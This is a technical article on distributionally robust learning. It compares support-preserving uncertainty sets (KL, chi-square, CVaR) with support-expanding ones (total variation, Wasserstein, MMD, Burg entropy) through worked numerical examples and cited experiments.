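# Support-preserving and support-expanding uncertainty sets in robust learning

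## Deployment shift, training data and uncertainty sets

Distributionally robust learning methods train a model on data that may not match the conditions in which people later use it. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples. Distributionally robust methods instead define a set of probability distributions around these examples and minimise the model's error on whichever distribution in the set gives the highest error. This set is usually called the uncertainty set, or the ambiguity set in much of the technical literature. Methods differ mainly in how they define it. Some sets only allow the training examples to be reweighted, while others also allow probability on inputs that do not appear in the training data.

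Distributionally robust optimization comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say it is usually traced to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. An earlier review with the same title, by Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), places it between two older approaches. Stochastic optimization assumes that the decision maker knows the distribution of outcomes exactly, while robust optimization assumes knowledge only of which outcomes are possible and prepares for the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization reduces to stochastic optimization when its uncertainty set contains a single distribution, and to robust optimization when the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes.

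### Expected loss and the training average

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z stand for one case that the model may meet, usually an input x together with its correct output y. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) puts a number on how badly the model does on that case. If cases arise according to a distribution P, the expected loss is the average of that number over P:

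$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Nobody can compute this quantity in practice, because nobody knows P. What practitioners have is n training examples. Empirical risk minimization, the standard way to train, puts the average over those examples in place of the expectation and chooses the θ that makes it smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

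In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis on shifting data, Michel (2021) states the assumption that connects the two formulas: the training examples come from one fixed distribution, and the model will later be used on new draws from that same distribution. Under this assumption, a given model's average training loss approaches its expected loss as n grows.

If deployment cases follow a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, the expected loss under Q is what matters, but the training average estimates the expected loss under P. More data from P makes that estimate more precise without correcting the mismatch. The average also hides where a model's errors fall. Suppose one model has loss 0 on 99% of the training examples and loss 10 on the remaining 1%, while another has loss 0.1 on every example. Both have an average loss of 0.1,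 so empirical risk minimization does not favor either. If the rare 1% of cases make up 30% at deployment, the first model's expected loss rises to 3 while the second model's stays at 0.1.

Michel gives the example of a translation system that is trained mostly on news articles and then has to translate social media comments. A person would call this the same task, although the comments are more informal. He also shows why no method can guard against every shift. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, deployment swaps the probabilities of the two answers for every input. Only the distribution has changed, but a model that did well before must now do badly. It is therefore necessary to decide first which shifts to protect against.

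### The min-max problem

Distributionally robust learning writes that decision into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set. The inner maximum is the highest expected loss over all distributions in $\mathcal{U}$, called the worst-case risk of the model θ. (Mathematicians write a supremum instead, because in some problems no single distribution attains the highest value.) We can picture an adversary who sees the model and then picks the distribution in the set with the highest expected loss. The trainer anticipates this and picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

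Early work defined $\mathcal{U}$ by fixing a few averages, such as the mean and variance in Scarf's problem. Kuhn and colleagues point out the drawback: very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets always let in some that ample data would rule out. Since the 2010s researchers have more often used a neighbourhood of the data:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, Q : D(Q, \hat{P}) \le r \,\}.$$

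The reference distribution $\hat{P}$, at the centre of the set, is usually the empirical distribution, which gives weight 1/n to each of the n training examples. D measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius r is the largest distance the set allows. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form and requires that D equal zero only when the two distributions are the same.

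When r = 0, the set contains only $\hat{P}$, and the min-max problem reduces to empirical risk minimization. How far the set can grow as r increases depends on D. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) gives the upper limit for sets that use the Wasserstein distance, which the next pages define. Once r reaches the largest distance between any two possible outcomes, the set contains every distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization.

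The radius r can allow for sampling error or for a difference between training and deployment, and these two reasons for choosing it are easy to confuse. Sampling error arises because a small sample, such as ten examples, represents its source distribution poorly. The allowance for it can fall to zero as the sample size n grows, in which case, as Kuhn and colleagues note, the robust problem becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. A difference between training and deployment does not shrink as n grows, so a radius that has to cover it cannot shrink either.

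The support of a distribution is the set of points on which it places its probability. For the empirical distribution, these are the training examples. A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution $\hat{P}$, written $Q \ll \hat{P}$, if Q gives no probability to any event to which $\hat{P}$ gives none. When $\hat{P}$ is the empirical distribution, such a Q can only reweight the training examples. An uncertainty set is support-preserving if all its members are absolutely continuous with respect to $\hat{P}$. It is support-expanding if some of its members give probability to points outside the support of $\hat{P}$.

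Whether an uncertainty set can give probability to unobserved values depends on the reference distribution $\hat{P}$ as much as on $D$. If a modeller fits a bell curve to the data and uses it as $\hat{P}$, the support is the whole line, so even a support-preserving set can give probability to unobserved values. Machine learning usually takes the empirical distribution as $\hat{P}$, and a support-preserving set then gives probability only to values in the data.

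### Subpopulation, covariate and concept shift

An uncertainty set might have to cover several kinds of shift. Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that all occur in the training distribution. If $p_g$ is the distribution of cases within group $g$, training data follow the mixture $\sum_g a_g p_g$ and deployment data follow $\sum_g b_g p_g$. For example, a model that predicts complications after surgery might be trained at a hospital where one patient in ten is over eighty, then used at a hospital where four in ten are. Patients over eighty are much alike in both places, but the model's errors on them count four times as much toward its average error at the second hospital.

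Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same, so p(x)p(y | x) becomes q(x)p(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labelled a cat, but the cartoons look nothing like the training photographs. Covariate shift can also be much milder, with familiar inputs only becoming more or less frequent, as in the hospital example if age is one of the inputs. The definition therefore does not specify whether deployment brings any new inputs.

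In concept shift, the distribution of labels given the input changes, so p(x)p(y | x) becomes p(x)q(y | x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signals. A controller counts the vehicles in each lane and has to anticipate traffic at the junction over the next few minutes. After a change in the wider traffic pattern, the same counts can lead to quite different traffic. The formula holds the input distribution fixed for clarity, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how such shifts affect estimates of class proportions, notes that concept shift may also change the input distribution.

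### Ratios, transport and kernel averages

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities that they give to each point. If $\hat{P}$ gives weight $p_i$ to point i and Q gives it weight $q_i$, then

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, \hat{P}) = \sum_i p_i \, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right) + c_f \cdot Q(\text{outside the support of } \hat{P}), \qquad c_f = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

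The generator f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and the growth constant $c_f$ is the amount added to the divergence per unit of probability that Q places outside the support. The generator t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence and (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence; both have an infinite growth constant. The generator ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, and its growth constant is ½. Kuhn and colleagues warn that much of the literature adds absolute continuity as a separate condition even where the growth constant is finite, so two papers on "total variation sets" may be about different sets.

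The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan γ that states how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. With d(z, ẑ) for the distance between two points and an exponent p of at least 1,

$$W_p(Q, \hat{P}) = \Big( \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat{z}) \sim \gamma}\,[\, d(z, \hat{z})^p \,] \Big)^{1/p}.$$

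The transport cost, here $d(z, \hat{z})^p$, is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $\hat{z}$ to $z$. It depends on the distance between the two points, not on density ratios, so the same formula applies when $z$ is outside the support.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two points are. The kernel maps each point to a vector, generally one with infinitely many coordinates, and the MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average vectors:

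$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q, \hat{P}) = \big\| \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[k(\cdot, z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat{P}}[k(\cdot, z)] \, \big\|.$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) uses this distance to define a ball around the empirical distribution. In *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhu and Diehl (2020) give a general method for building uncertainty sets from the function spaces that kernels generate.

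### Ten points on a line

Ten training points on a line are enough to compare these distances. Nine are at x = 0 and one is at x = 1. The loss at a point is x², which could be the squared error of a model that always predicts 0 when the right answer is x. The model stays fixed, which removes the outer minimum and leaves only the choice of the worst distribution. The reference distribution gives probability 0.9 to x = 0 and 0.1 to x = 1, so the expected loss under it is 0.1.

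We compare three candidate deployment distributions. The first keeps both points and doubles the weight of x = 1. The second and third keep the original weights but move the point at x = 1 to x = 1.2 and x = 5, respectively. We compute the distances from the formulas above, using p = 1 for the Wasserstein distance and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) for the MMD.

| Distribution | Expected loss | Kullback-Leibler | Total variation | Wasserstein | MMD |
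|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1 (reference) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 at 0, 0.2 at 1 | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1.2 | 0.144 | ∞ | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 5 | 2.5 | ∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.141 |

The four measures differ on which of these distributions is close to the data. A Kullback-Leibler set of any finite radius excludes the distributions with a point at 1.2 or at 5, although the one at 1.2 differs from the data by what could be a small measurement error. Total variation puts all three candidates at the same distance because it measures how much probability moved, not how far. In Wasserstein distance, the shift to 1.2 is closest to the data and the shift to 5 is farthest, at four times the distance of the reweighted distribution. The MMD ranks them in the same order, but with this kernel it barely increases over long distances,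 so a shift to x = 50 would give almost exactly the same MMD as the shift to x = 5.

A trainer therefore has to decide whether the set may only change the weights 0.9 and 0.1 or may also put probability at new points such as x = 1.2 or x = 5. One reason to allow new points is that the process that produced the ten observations is unlikely to produce only zeros and ones. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes the related argument that Wasserstein sets around the data contain continuous as well as discrete distributions, whereas Kullback-Leibler sets typically fail as confidence sets for the unknown distribution. However, x = 5 may be impossible, and training a model to handle it can reduce accuracy on the cases that do occur.

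## The case for reweighting the observed data

Three common support-preserving sets use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Pearson chi-square (χ²) divergence, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst part of a distribution.

Reweighting the observed data does not require assuming any outputs. Every distribution in a support-preserving set consists of recorded inputs with their recorded outputs, in different proportions. A new point, such as an input halfway between two recorded ones, has no recorded output, so anyone who adds it must assume one.

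In operations research, the same argument applies to scenarios, the possible outcomes that a planner prepares for. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan find divergence sets attractive because the calculation uses only the scenarios of interest, which keeps the problem small enough to solve. If all the scenarios come from observation and the planner has little theory about the process, they recommend a divergence with an infinite growth constant, which cannot give probability to an unobserved scenario. If experts can also name plausible scenarios that nobody has yet observed, Love and Bayraksan consider a divergence with a finite growth constant worth using.

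In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; published in *Management Science* in 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues want an uncertainty set to agree with the available data, have a statistical meaning, and lead to a problem that a computer can solve at scale. They centre their sets on the observed frequencies, which meets the first requirement. To meet the second, they choose the radius so that the set is an approximate confidence region for the true probabilities.

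Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use reweighting to train machine learning models that also do well on small groups, such as people with minority accents in speech recognition. If the trainer has examples from the deployment distribution, importance weighting can correct for its difference from the training distribution by weighting each training example according to how much more or less common such cases are at deployment. Usually nobody can collect those examples in advance. Duchi and Namkoong describe their method as importance weighting without a known target, since it protects against every reweighting within a chosen radius.

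### From n weights to two variables

When the reference distribution is the empirical one, each member of a support-preserving set is a list of n weights. For a model with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on the training examples, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(n q_i) \le r, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1, \quad q_i \ge 0.$$

With a million examples the adversary has a million numbers to choose. Ben-Tal and colleagues use duality to replace this maximum with a minimum over two variables that has the same value:

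$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \mu} \; \Big\{ \mu + \lambda r + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\lambda}\Big) \Big\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\,\{ st - f(t) \}.$$

The variable λ is the penalty, in units of loss, for each unit of divergence, and μ enforces the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Since the inner problem is now a minimisation, the trainer can minimise over θ, λ and μ together, and if the loss is convex in θ, the whole problem is convex. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that standard solvers can handle this problem for most of the divergences in common use, including KL and χ², so the reformulation meets their third requirement.

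At each training step, Duchi and Namkoong's algorithm computes the loss on every example, finds the worst-case weights by a fast search, and adjusts θ using the weighted sum of the examples' gradients. Empirical risk minimization uses the same sum with every weight equal to 1/n. Duchi and Namkoong concede that Wasserstein sets can contain distributions with a different support and call this satisfying, but in 2018 they judged such sets tractable only under restrictive conditions.

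### Exponential weights under the Kullback-Leibler divergence

For the KL divergence, the worst-case weights have a simple formula. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another cannot raise the expected loss by more than the extra divergence costs. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero for each weight gives

$$\ell_i - \lambda\big(\log(n q_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0,$$

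where μ is again a constant that makes the weights sum to 1. Solving for the weights gives

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/λ). An example whose loss is λ higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. A larger radius makes λ smaller, so the weights become more unequal. As λ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the examples with the highest loss.

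In the ten-point example, where the losses are 0 and 1, a KL radius of 0.511 corresponds to λ = 0.455. The point at x = 1 therefore gets exp(1/0.455) = 9 times the weight of each of the other nine points, or as much as all of them combined. This raises its weight from 10% to 50% and the worst-case risk from 0.1 to 0.5.

The next table gives the radius at which each kind of set reaches a given worst-case risk. Because the only nonzero loss is 1, the risk equals the weight at x = 1. The χ² column uses the generator (t − 1)², and the last column gives the CVaR level α, which limits each example's weight to 1/(αn).

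| Weight at x = 1 (equal to the risk) | KL radius | λ | χ² radius | CVaR level α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 1.233 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.455 | 1.778 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.228 | 7.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |

At a KL radius of log 10 (about 2.303), all the weight is at x = 1 and the worst-case risk is 1. A larger radius changes nothing, because there is no more weight to move. In general, the worst-case risk of a support-preserving set around the empirical distribution cannot exceed the highest loss on any training example. If every deployment case were at x = 1.2, the expected loss would be 1.44, which is above the worst-case risk at every radius.

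### Chi-square and CVaR weights

With only two distinct losses, all three sets can produce the same weights. They differ once there are more. For the generator (t − 1)², the worst-case weight is proportional to the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold η, and an example below the threshold gets no weight:

$$q_i \;\propto\; \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0).$$

With the (t − 1)² version of the χ² distance, the weight grows linearly with the loss instead of exponentially. Ben-Tal and colleagues and Love and Bayraksan call this version the modified χ² distance. Their unmodified χ² distance has a finite growth constant, so it can give probability to unobserved points. CVaR gives the largest permitted weight, 1/(αn), to the examples with the highest losses until the weights sum to 1, and the example at the cut-off may get only part of that weight.

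Love and Bayraksan illustrate the difference with an electricity supply problem in which a planner decides how much generating capacity to build before knowing demand. They gave six scenarios a weight of 1/6 each and chose the radius of each uncertainty set to give the same approximate 95% confidence level. Under the χ² set, the most costly scenario received weight 0.635, two others received 0.229 and 0.135, and the remaining three received none. Under the KL set, the most costly scenario received 0.721, the same two others received 0.151 and 0.105, and the remaining three each kept about 0.01 or less.

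As the radius grows, the worst-case distribution in the χ² set drops scenarios one at a time, starting with the lowest-loss scenario. In the KL set, it keeps every scenario until λ reaches 0, then drops all but the highest-loss scenarios at once. Love and Bayraksan suggest that planners with high-quality observations may want to avoid divergences that can drop a scenario. KL, χ² and CVaR can all do so, which weakens the claim that these sets are faithful to the data. One remedy is to average CVaR with the ordinary expected loss, because every observed scenario then keeps some weight.

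This concentration on high losses also changes how a model's errors are distributed. Duchi and Namkoong trained a linear model on 1,800 American communities to predict violent crime rates from 122 attributes, and tested it on another 318. Over 50 random splits, χ² reweighting gave much smaller losses on the worst-predicted communities than three standard regularisation methods, which limit the size of the model's coefficients. Its median losses were similar or slightly higher. The training and test communities came from the same dataset, so the result concerns the spread of errors within one distribution and does not test a shift.

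### CVaR and subpopulations

CVaR at level α is the expected loss over the worst fraction α of the distribution. Duchi and Namkoong express it as a worst-case risk over the set

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha = \{\, Q : P = \beta Q + (1-\beta) Q' \text{ for some distribution } Q' \text{ and some } \beta \in [\alpha, 1] \,\},$$

where P is the reference distribution. The condition means that P is a mixture in which Q has a share of at least α, so Q is a subpopulation of P with at least that share. The same set contains exactly the distributions that give no event more than 1/α times its probability under P. To see why, suppose Q satisfies this limit. Then subtracting αQ from P leaves no negative probability, and what remains, rescaled to sum to 1, serves as Q′. Conversely, if P contains Q with share β, then Q cannot exceed P/β anywhere, and P/β is at most P/α.

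If CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.3, every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of P has an expected loss of at most 0.3. The trainer does not need to know which groups exist or which example belongs to which group. The groups may overlap, and they need not correspond to any recorded attribute.

In the earlier hospital example, the share of patients over eighty rises from one in ten to four in ten. The largest reweighting factor is therefore 4, so CVaR at α = 0.25 covers the shift. A KL set needs a radius of 0.311, and a χ² set needs 1. If the second hospital admitted only patients over eighty, CVaR would need α = 0.1.

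KL and χ² sets give the same guarantee if their radius is large enough. A subpopulation with share α has a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the whole, the largest in the CVaR set, so a KL set with that radius contains the CVaR set. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for χ² sets. With the generator (t − 1)², their radius is (1/α − 1)², although 1/α − 1 is enough. On the ten points with α = 0.2, CVaR gives a worst-case risk of 0.5. With a χ² set, the risk is 0.7 at radius 4 and 1 at radius 16, the radius used in the proof. Both χ² guarantees are valid, but they also protect against distributions that are not subpopulations of the required size.

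Recorded examples can also contain errors. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, and the worst-case distribution in each of the three sets gives high-loss examples more weight. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Both CVaR and χ² training gave lower accuracy than empirical risk minimization, on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

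After the researchers removed the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, CVaR and χ² training became accurate and stable. This rule deletes hard but valid examples along with errors, so the improvement alone does not show that errors caused the problem. The researchers got cleaner evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset. Empirical risk minimization then lost only a little accuracy, while both reweighting methods again did much worse.

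### Unseen inputs and the population ball

The main objection to reweighting is that deployment brings inputs absent from the sample. This happens even without a shift. For example, if the inputs include a patient's blood pressure, weight and test results, hardly any new patient will match a training patient exactly. The deployment distribution then lies outside every KL, χ² or CVaR set around the sample, however large.

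Defenders reply that the sample is not the real target. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish two sets with the same divergence and the same radius. One is a ball around the population distribution P, from which the training examples come:

$$\mathcal{U}(P) = \{\, Q \ll P : D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le r \,\}.$$

The sample ball, $\mathcal{U}(\hat{P})$, has the same form as the population ball but is centred on the empirical distribution. The goal is a low worst-case risk over the population ball, which may include continuous distributions and cover inputs that nobody has recorded. The trainer cannot compute that risk, so they estimate it with the worst-case risk over the sample ball. Empirical risk minimization also uses the sample to estimate a risk over the population, so if unseen inputs alone made reweighting fail, they would make ordinary training fail too.

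This estimate can be poor in a small sample. Suppose the ten points came from a population with probability 0.9 at x = 0, 0.09 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 5. Ten draws will miss x = 5 about 90% of the time. The worst tenth of the population consists of the cases at x = 1 and x = 5, and its expected loss is 3.4, compared with 1 for the worst tenth of the observed points. With 1,000 draws, the sample would almost certainly include some cases at x = 5, and the estimate would usually be much closer.

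Duchi and Namkoong prove how fast the gap closes. They consider divergences whose generator grows like tᵏ, where k = 2 gives χ² and smaller values of k give larger sets at the same radius. For losses between 0 and a fixed maximum, the difference between the two worst-case risks shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For χ² the rate is n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as much. Provably, no method can achieve a better rate in n for every population. Larger sets put more weight on rare cases with high losses, so the sample has to contain enough of those cases to estimate their effect.

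The theorem does not cover all three sets. It excludes KL, the limit of this family as k approaches 1, where the rate becomes arbitrarily slow. For KL sets, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the sample's worst-case risk converges to the population's under conditions on the loss, but they give no rate. Without those conditions, the population's KL worst-case risk can be infinite, even though the sample's is always finite. The theorem also does not formally include CVaR, the limit as k goes to infinity.

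The theorem's constants are also large. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1 and a χ² radius that covers the hospital shift, the 90% confidence bound on the difference between the two worst-case risks is 3.5 with 10,000 examples. That bound is useless because neither risk can exceed 1. With a million examples, it is 0.41. The theorem therefore shows how the error falls as data accumulate, but it cannot be used to certify a particular model at ordinary sample sizes.

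### How the model class covers unseen inputs

The bound must hold for every model in the class, because training picks a model after seeing the data. With enough freedom, the trainer could find a model that does well on the n examples by chance and badly elsewhere. Duchi and Namkoong extend the bound from one fixed model to the whole class by counting how many models it takes to come within a small distance of every model in the class. If that number is modest, low worst-case risk on the sample implies low worst-case risk in the population, up to the estimation error. The population risk includes the loss on inputs that did not occur in the sample, so limiting the model class lets the guarantee cover them.

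One of their simulations shows how this can work. Each case had two input variables and a number G between 0 and 1 that the trainer could not see. The correct regression coefficients moved gradually from one pair of values to another as G increased. The 1,000 training examples included no case with G exactly 0, and cases with low G were rarer than those with high G. The trainer also had 100 additional examples with G = 0.5 for choosing the divergence and the radius. The reweighted model did well on cases with G = 0 and lost little average accuracy. Cases near G = 0 occurred in training, and a linear model that fits them also fits cases at G = 0.

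The guarantee weakens as the model class grows. When the loss changes smoothly with d parameters, the error bound increases with the square root of d. The bound is therefore not useful for models with many more parameters than training examples, including large neural networks that fit the training data perfectly. Reweighting also raises separate problems for these networks.

### Inputs outside the population's support

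The reply covers only inputs that are possible under P. In the earlier example of a program that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and is then used on cartoons, cartoons may have probability 0 under P, and therefore under every distribution in the population ball. More photographs do not help, because they only make the sample ball a more accurate estimate of a worst-case risk that excludes cartoons. Two models that agree on every photograph have the same worst-case risk, even if one gets every cartoon wrong.

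Duchi and Namkoong tested a case close to this one. They trained a classifier on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing a small share of them with typed digits in various fonts. The classifier used features from a neural network trained on the same images, and it had no labels showing which images were typed. The table compares the errors of empirical risk minimization and χ² reweighting on new typed digits.

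| Share of typed digits in training | Error without reweighting | Error with χ² reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

When a tenth of the training images were typed, reweighting removed about 70% of the error on typed digits. Error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%. When no training image was typed, reweighting removed only about 3% of the error. Error on typed nines fell from 30.12% to 25.98%, but error on typed sixes rose from 35.63% to 38.39%. Adding the first 60 typed images without reweighting lowered the overall error by 5.21 percentage points, about nine times as much as reweighting did without any typed images.

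## The case for total variation, contamination and kernel discrepancy sets

In the typed-digit experiment, reweighting achieved little when the training data contained no typed digits. Total variation, contamination and MMD sets can give probability to such inputs. Total variation is an f-divergence, yet many papers say that f-divergence sets only reweight the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) states that any f-divergence set around the empirical distribution contains only distributions with the same finite support. This is correct for KL and the modified χ² distance, but wrong for total variation and several other divergences unless absolute continuity is added as a separate condition. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier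 theory on total variation sets in robust reinforcement learning relied on a definition that implicitly requires absolute continuity.

### What an unseen point costs

A point with probability p under the reference distribution and q under Q adds p·f(q/p) to the divergence, which equals q·f(t)/t with t = q/p. As p shrinks to zero with q fixed, t goes to infinity and this contribution approaches q·$c_f$, where the growth constant $c_f$ is the limit of f(t)/t. This is the contribution of a point that the reference distribution never produces. The limit always exists because the generator f is convex with f(1) = 0. The slope of the line from (1, 0) to (t, f(t)), which has the same limit as f(t)/t, therefore never falls as t increases, so it either levels off at a finite number or grows without limit.

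Adding up the contributions of all points gives the earlier formula for an f-divergence, a sum over the observed points plus $c_f$ times the probability of unseen points under Q.

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) proves the same decomposition for distributions that need not be discrete. The proof writes both distributions as densities relative to a third that dominates both, then splits the integral into the region where the reference density is positive and the region where it is zero. In the second region, the integrand is $c_f$ times the density of Q.

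In the ten-point example, the distribution with 0.9 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 1.2 has a divergence of 0.2 under the generator |t − 1|. The point at 0 contributes nothing, while the lost point at x = 1 and the new point at x = 1.2 contribute 0.1 each. This is twice the total variation distance of 0.1 in the earlier table, which used the generator ½|t − 1|.

### Divergences that pop or suppress points

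Love and Bayraksan say that a divergence can "pop" a point if its sets can contain distributions that give probability to a point with none under the reference distribution. It can "suppress" a point if its sets can contain distributions that give no probability to a point with some under the reference distribution. A divergence can pop points when $c_f$ is finite and suppress them when $f(0)$ is finite. The next table applies both tests to the divergences' generators.

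| Divergence | f(t) | f(0) | Growth constant | Can suppress | Can pop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ | yes | no |
| Modified χ² (Pearson) | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | yes | no |
| Variation | \|t − 1\| | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Burg entropy (reverse KL) | −log t + t − 1 | ∞ | 1 | no | yes |
| χ² (Neyman) | (t − 1)²/t | ∞ | 1 | no | yes |
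| J-divergence | (t − 1) log t | ∞ | ∞ | no | no |

Blanchet and colleagues' table marks Neyman's χ² as having an infinite growth constant, but dividing the generator by t gives (t − 1)²/t² = 1 − 2/t + 1/t², which tends to 1 as t grows. The table also marks the whole Cressie-Read family, with parameter θ, as finite. That is correct for θ below 1, where the limit is 1/(1 − θ). For θ above 1, the range Duchi and Namkoong use, the generator grows like $t^\theta$ and the limit is infinite. A reader who picks a divergence from the table could therefore get a support-preserving set when they wanted a support-expanding one, or the reverse.

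Swapping the two distributions in a divergence replaces f(t) by t·f(1/t). The value of the new generator at zero is the growth constant of the old one, so a divergence that can pop becomes one that can suppress, and vice versa. Authors disagree on the order of the arguments for KL. The KL divergence in the table is the sum of q log(q/p), which is infinite if Q puts mass on an unseen point. The sum of p log(p/q) remains finite in that case, but it is infinite if Q drops an observed point. Love and Bayraksan name three groups of researchers who call this second quantity, or an equivalent of it, the KL divergence. A "KL set" may therefore allow new points in one paper and exclude them in another, so a reader has to check the formula.

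Computation gives another reason to choose a support-expanding divergence. Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures*, consider planning problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many depots to open before a disaster. With the variation distance, the robust version stays a linear problem with whole-number variables, which standard software handles well. KL adds exponential terms, which make the best solution harder to find. They also think the variation distance describes a planner's attitude to uncertainty crudely, since it penalizes small and large changes at the same rate.

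### How much probability can go to unseen points

Suppose Q gives total probability u to unseen points and 1 − u to the observed ones. Because f is convex, the cheapest way to free up u is to shrink every observed weight by the same factor. The observed points then cost f(1 − u) in total, and the unseen ones cost $c_f u$. A set of radius r therefore allows any u that satisfies

$$f(1-u) + c_f\, u \le r .$$

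For the Burg entropy, the left side simplifies to −log(1 − u), so u can be at most 1 − e^(−r). The other cases are just as easy to solve.

| Divergence | Largest u at radius r | At r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, Pearson χ² | 0 | 0 |
| Variation | r/2 | 0.05 |
| Neyman χ² | r/(1 + r) | 0.091 |
| Burg entropy | 1 − e^(−r) | 0.095 |
| Hellinger | r − r²/4 | 0.0975 |

These numbers depend on the scaling of the generator. With ½|t − 1| in place of |t − 1|, the variation entry at radius 0.1 would be 0.1. At radius 2, the variation and Hellinger sets can move all the probability to unseen points. The Burg and Neyman sets cannot do this at any finite radius, because they must leave some weight on every observed point.

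The weight on unobserved scenarios can become large when data are scarce. In another run of their electricity problem, Love and Bayraksan left the most costly of the six scenarios unobserved and gave each of the other five a single observation. They set the radius of a Burg entropy set at 1.107, again for an approximate 95% confidence level. The worst-case distribution gave the unobserved scenario a weight of 0.627. The formula allows up to 0.669 at this radius, but part of the radius went to shifting weight toward the more costly of the observed scenarios.

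Love and Bayraksan prove that only the scenario with the highest loss can "pop", meaning that it has zero probability in the nominal distribution but positive probability in the worst case. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to continuous spaces. If the possible cases form a closed and bounded set, some worst-case distribution uses at most n + 1 points, the n observed points and one point where the loss is highest. How much of the set's radius that extra point uses depends on its probability and not on its distance from the data, so the adversary always picks the point with the highest loss, however far away it is.

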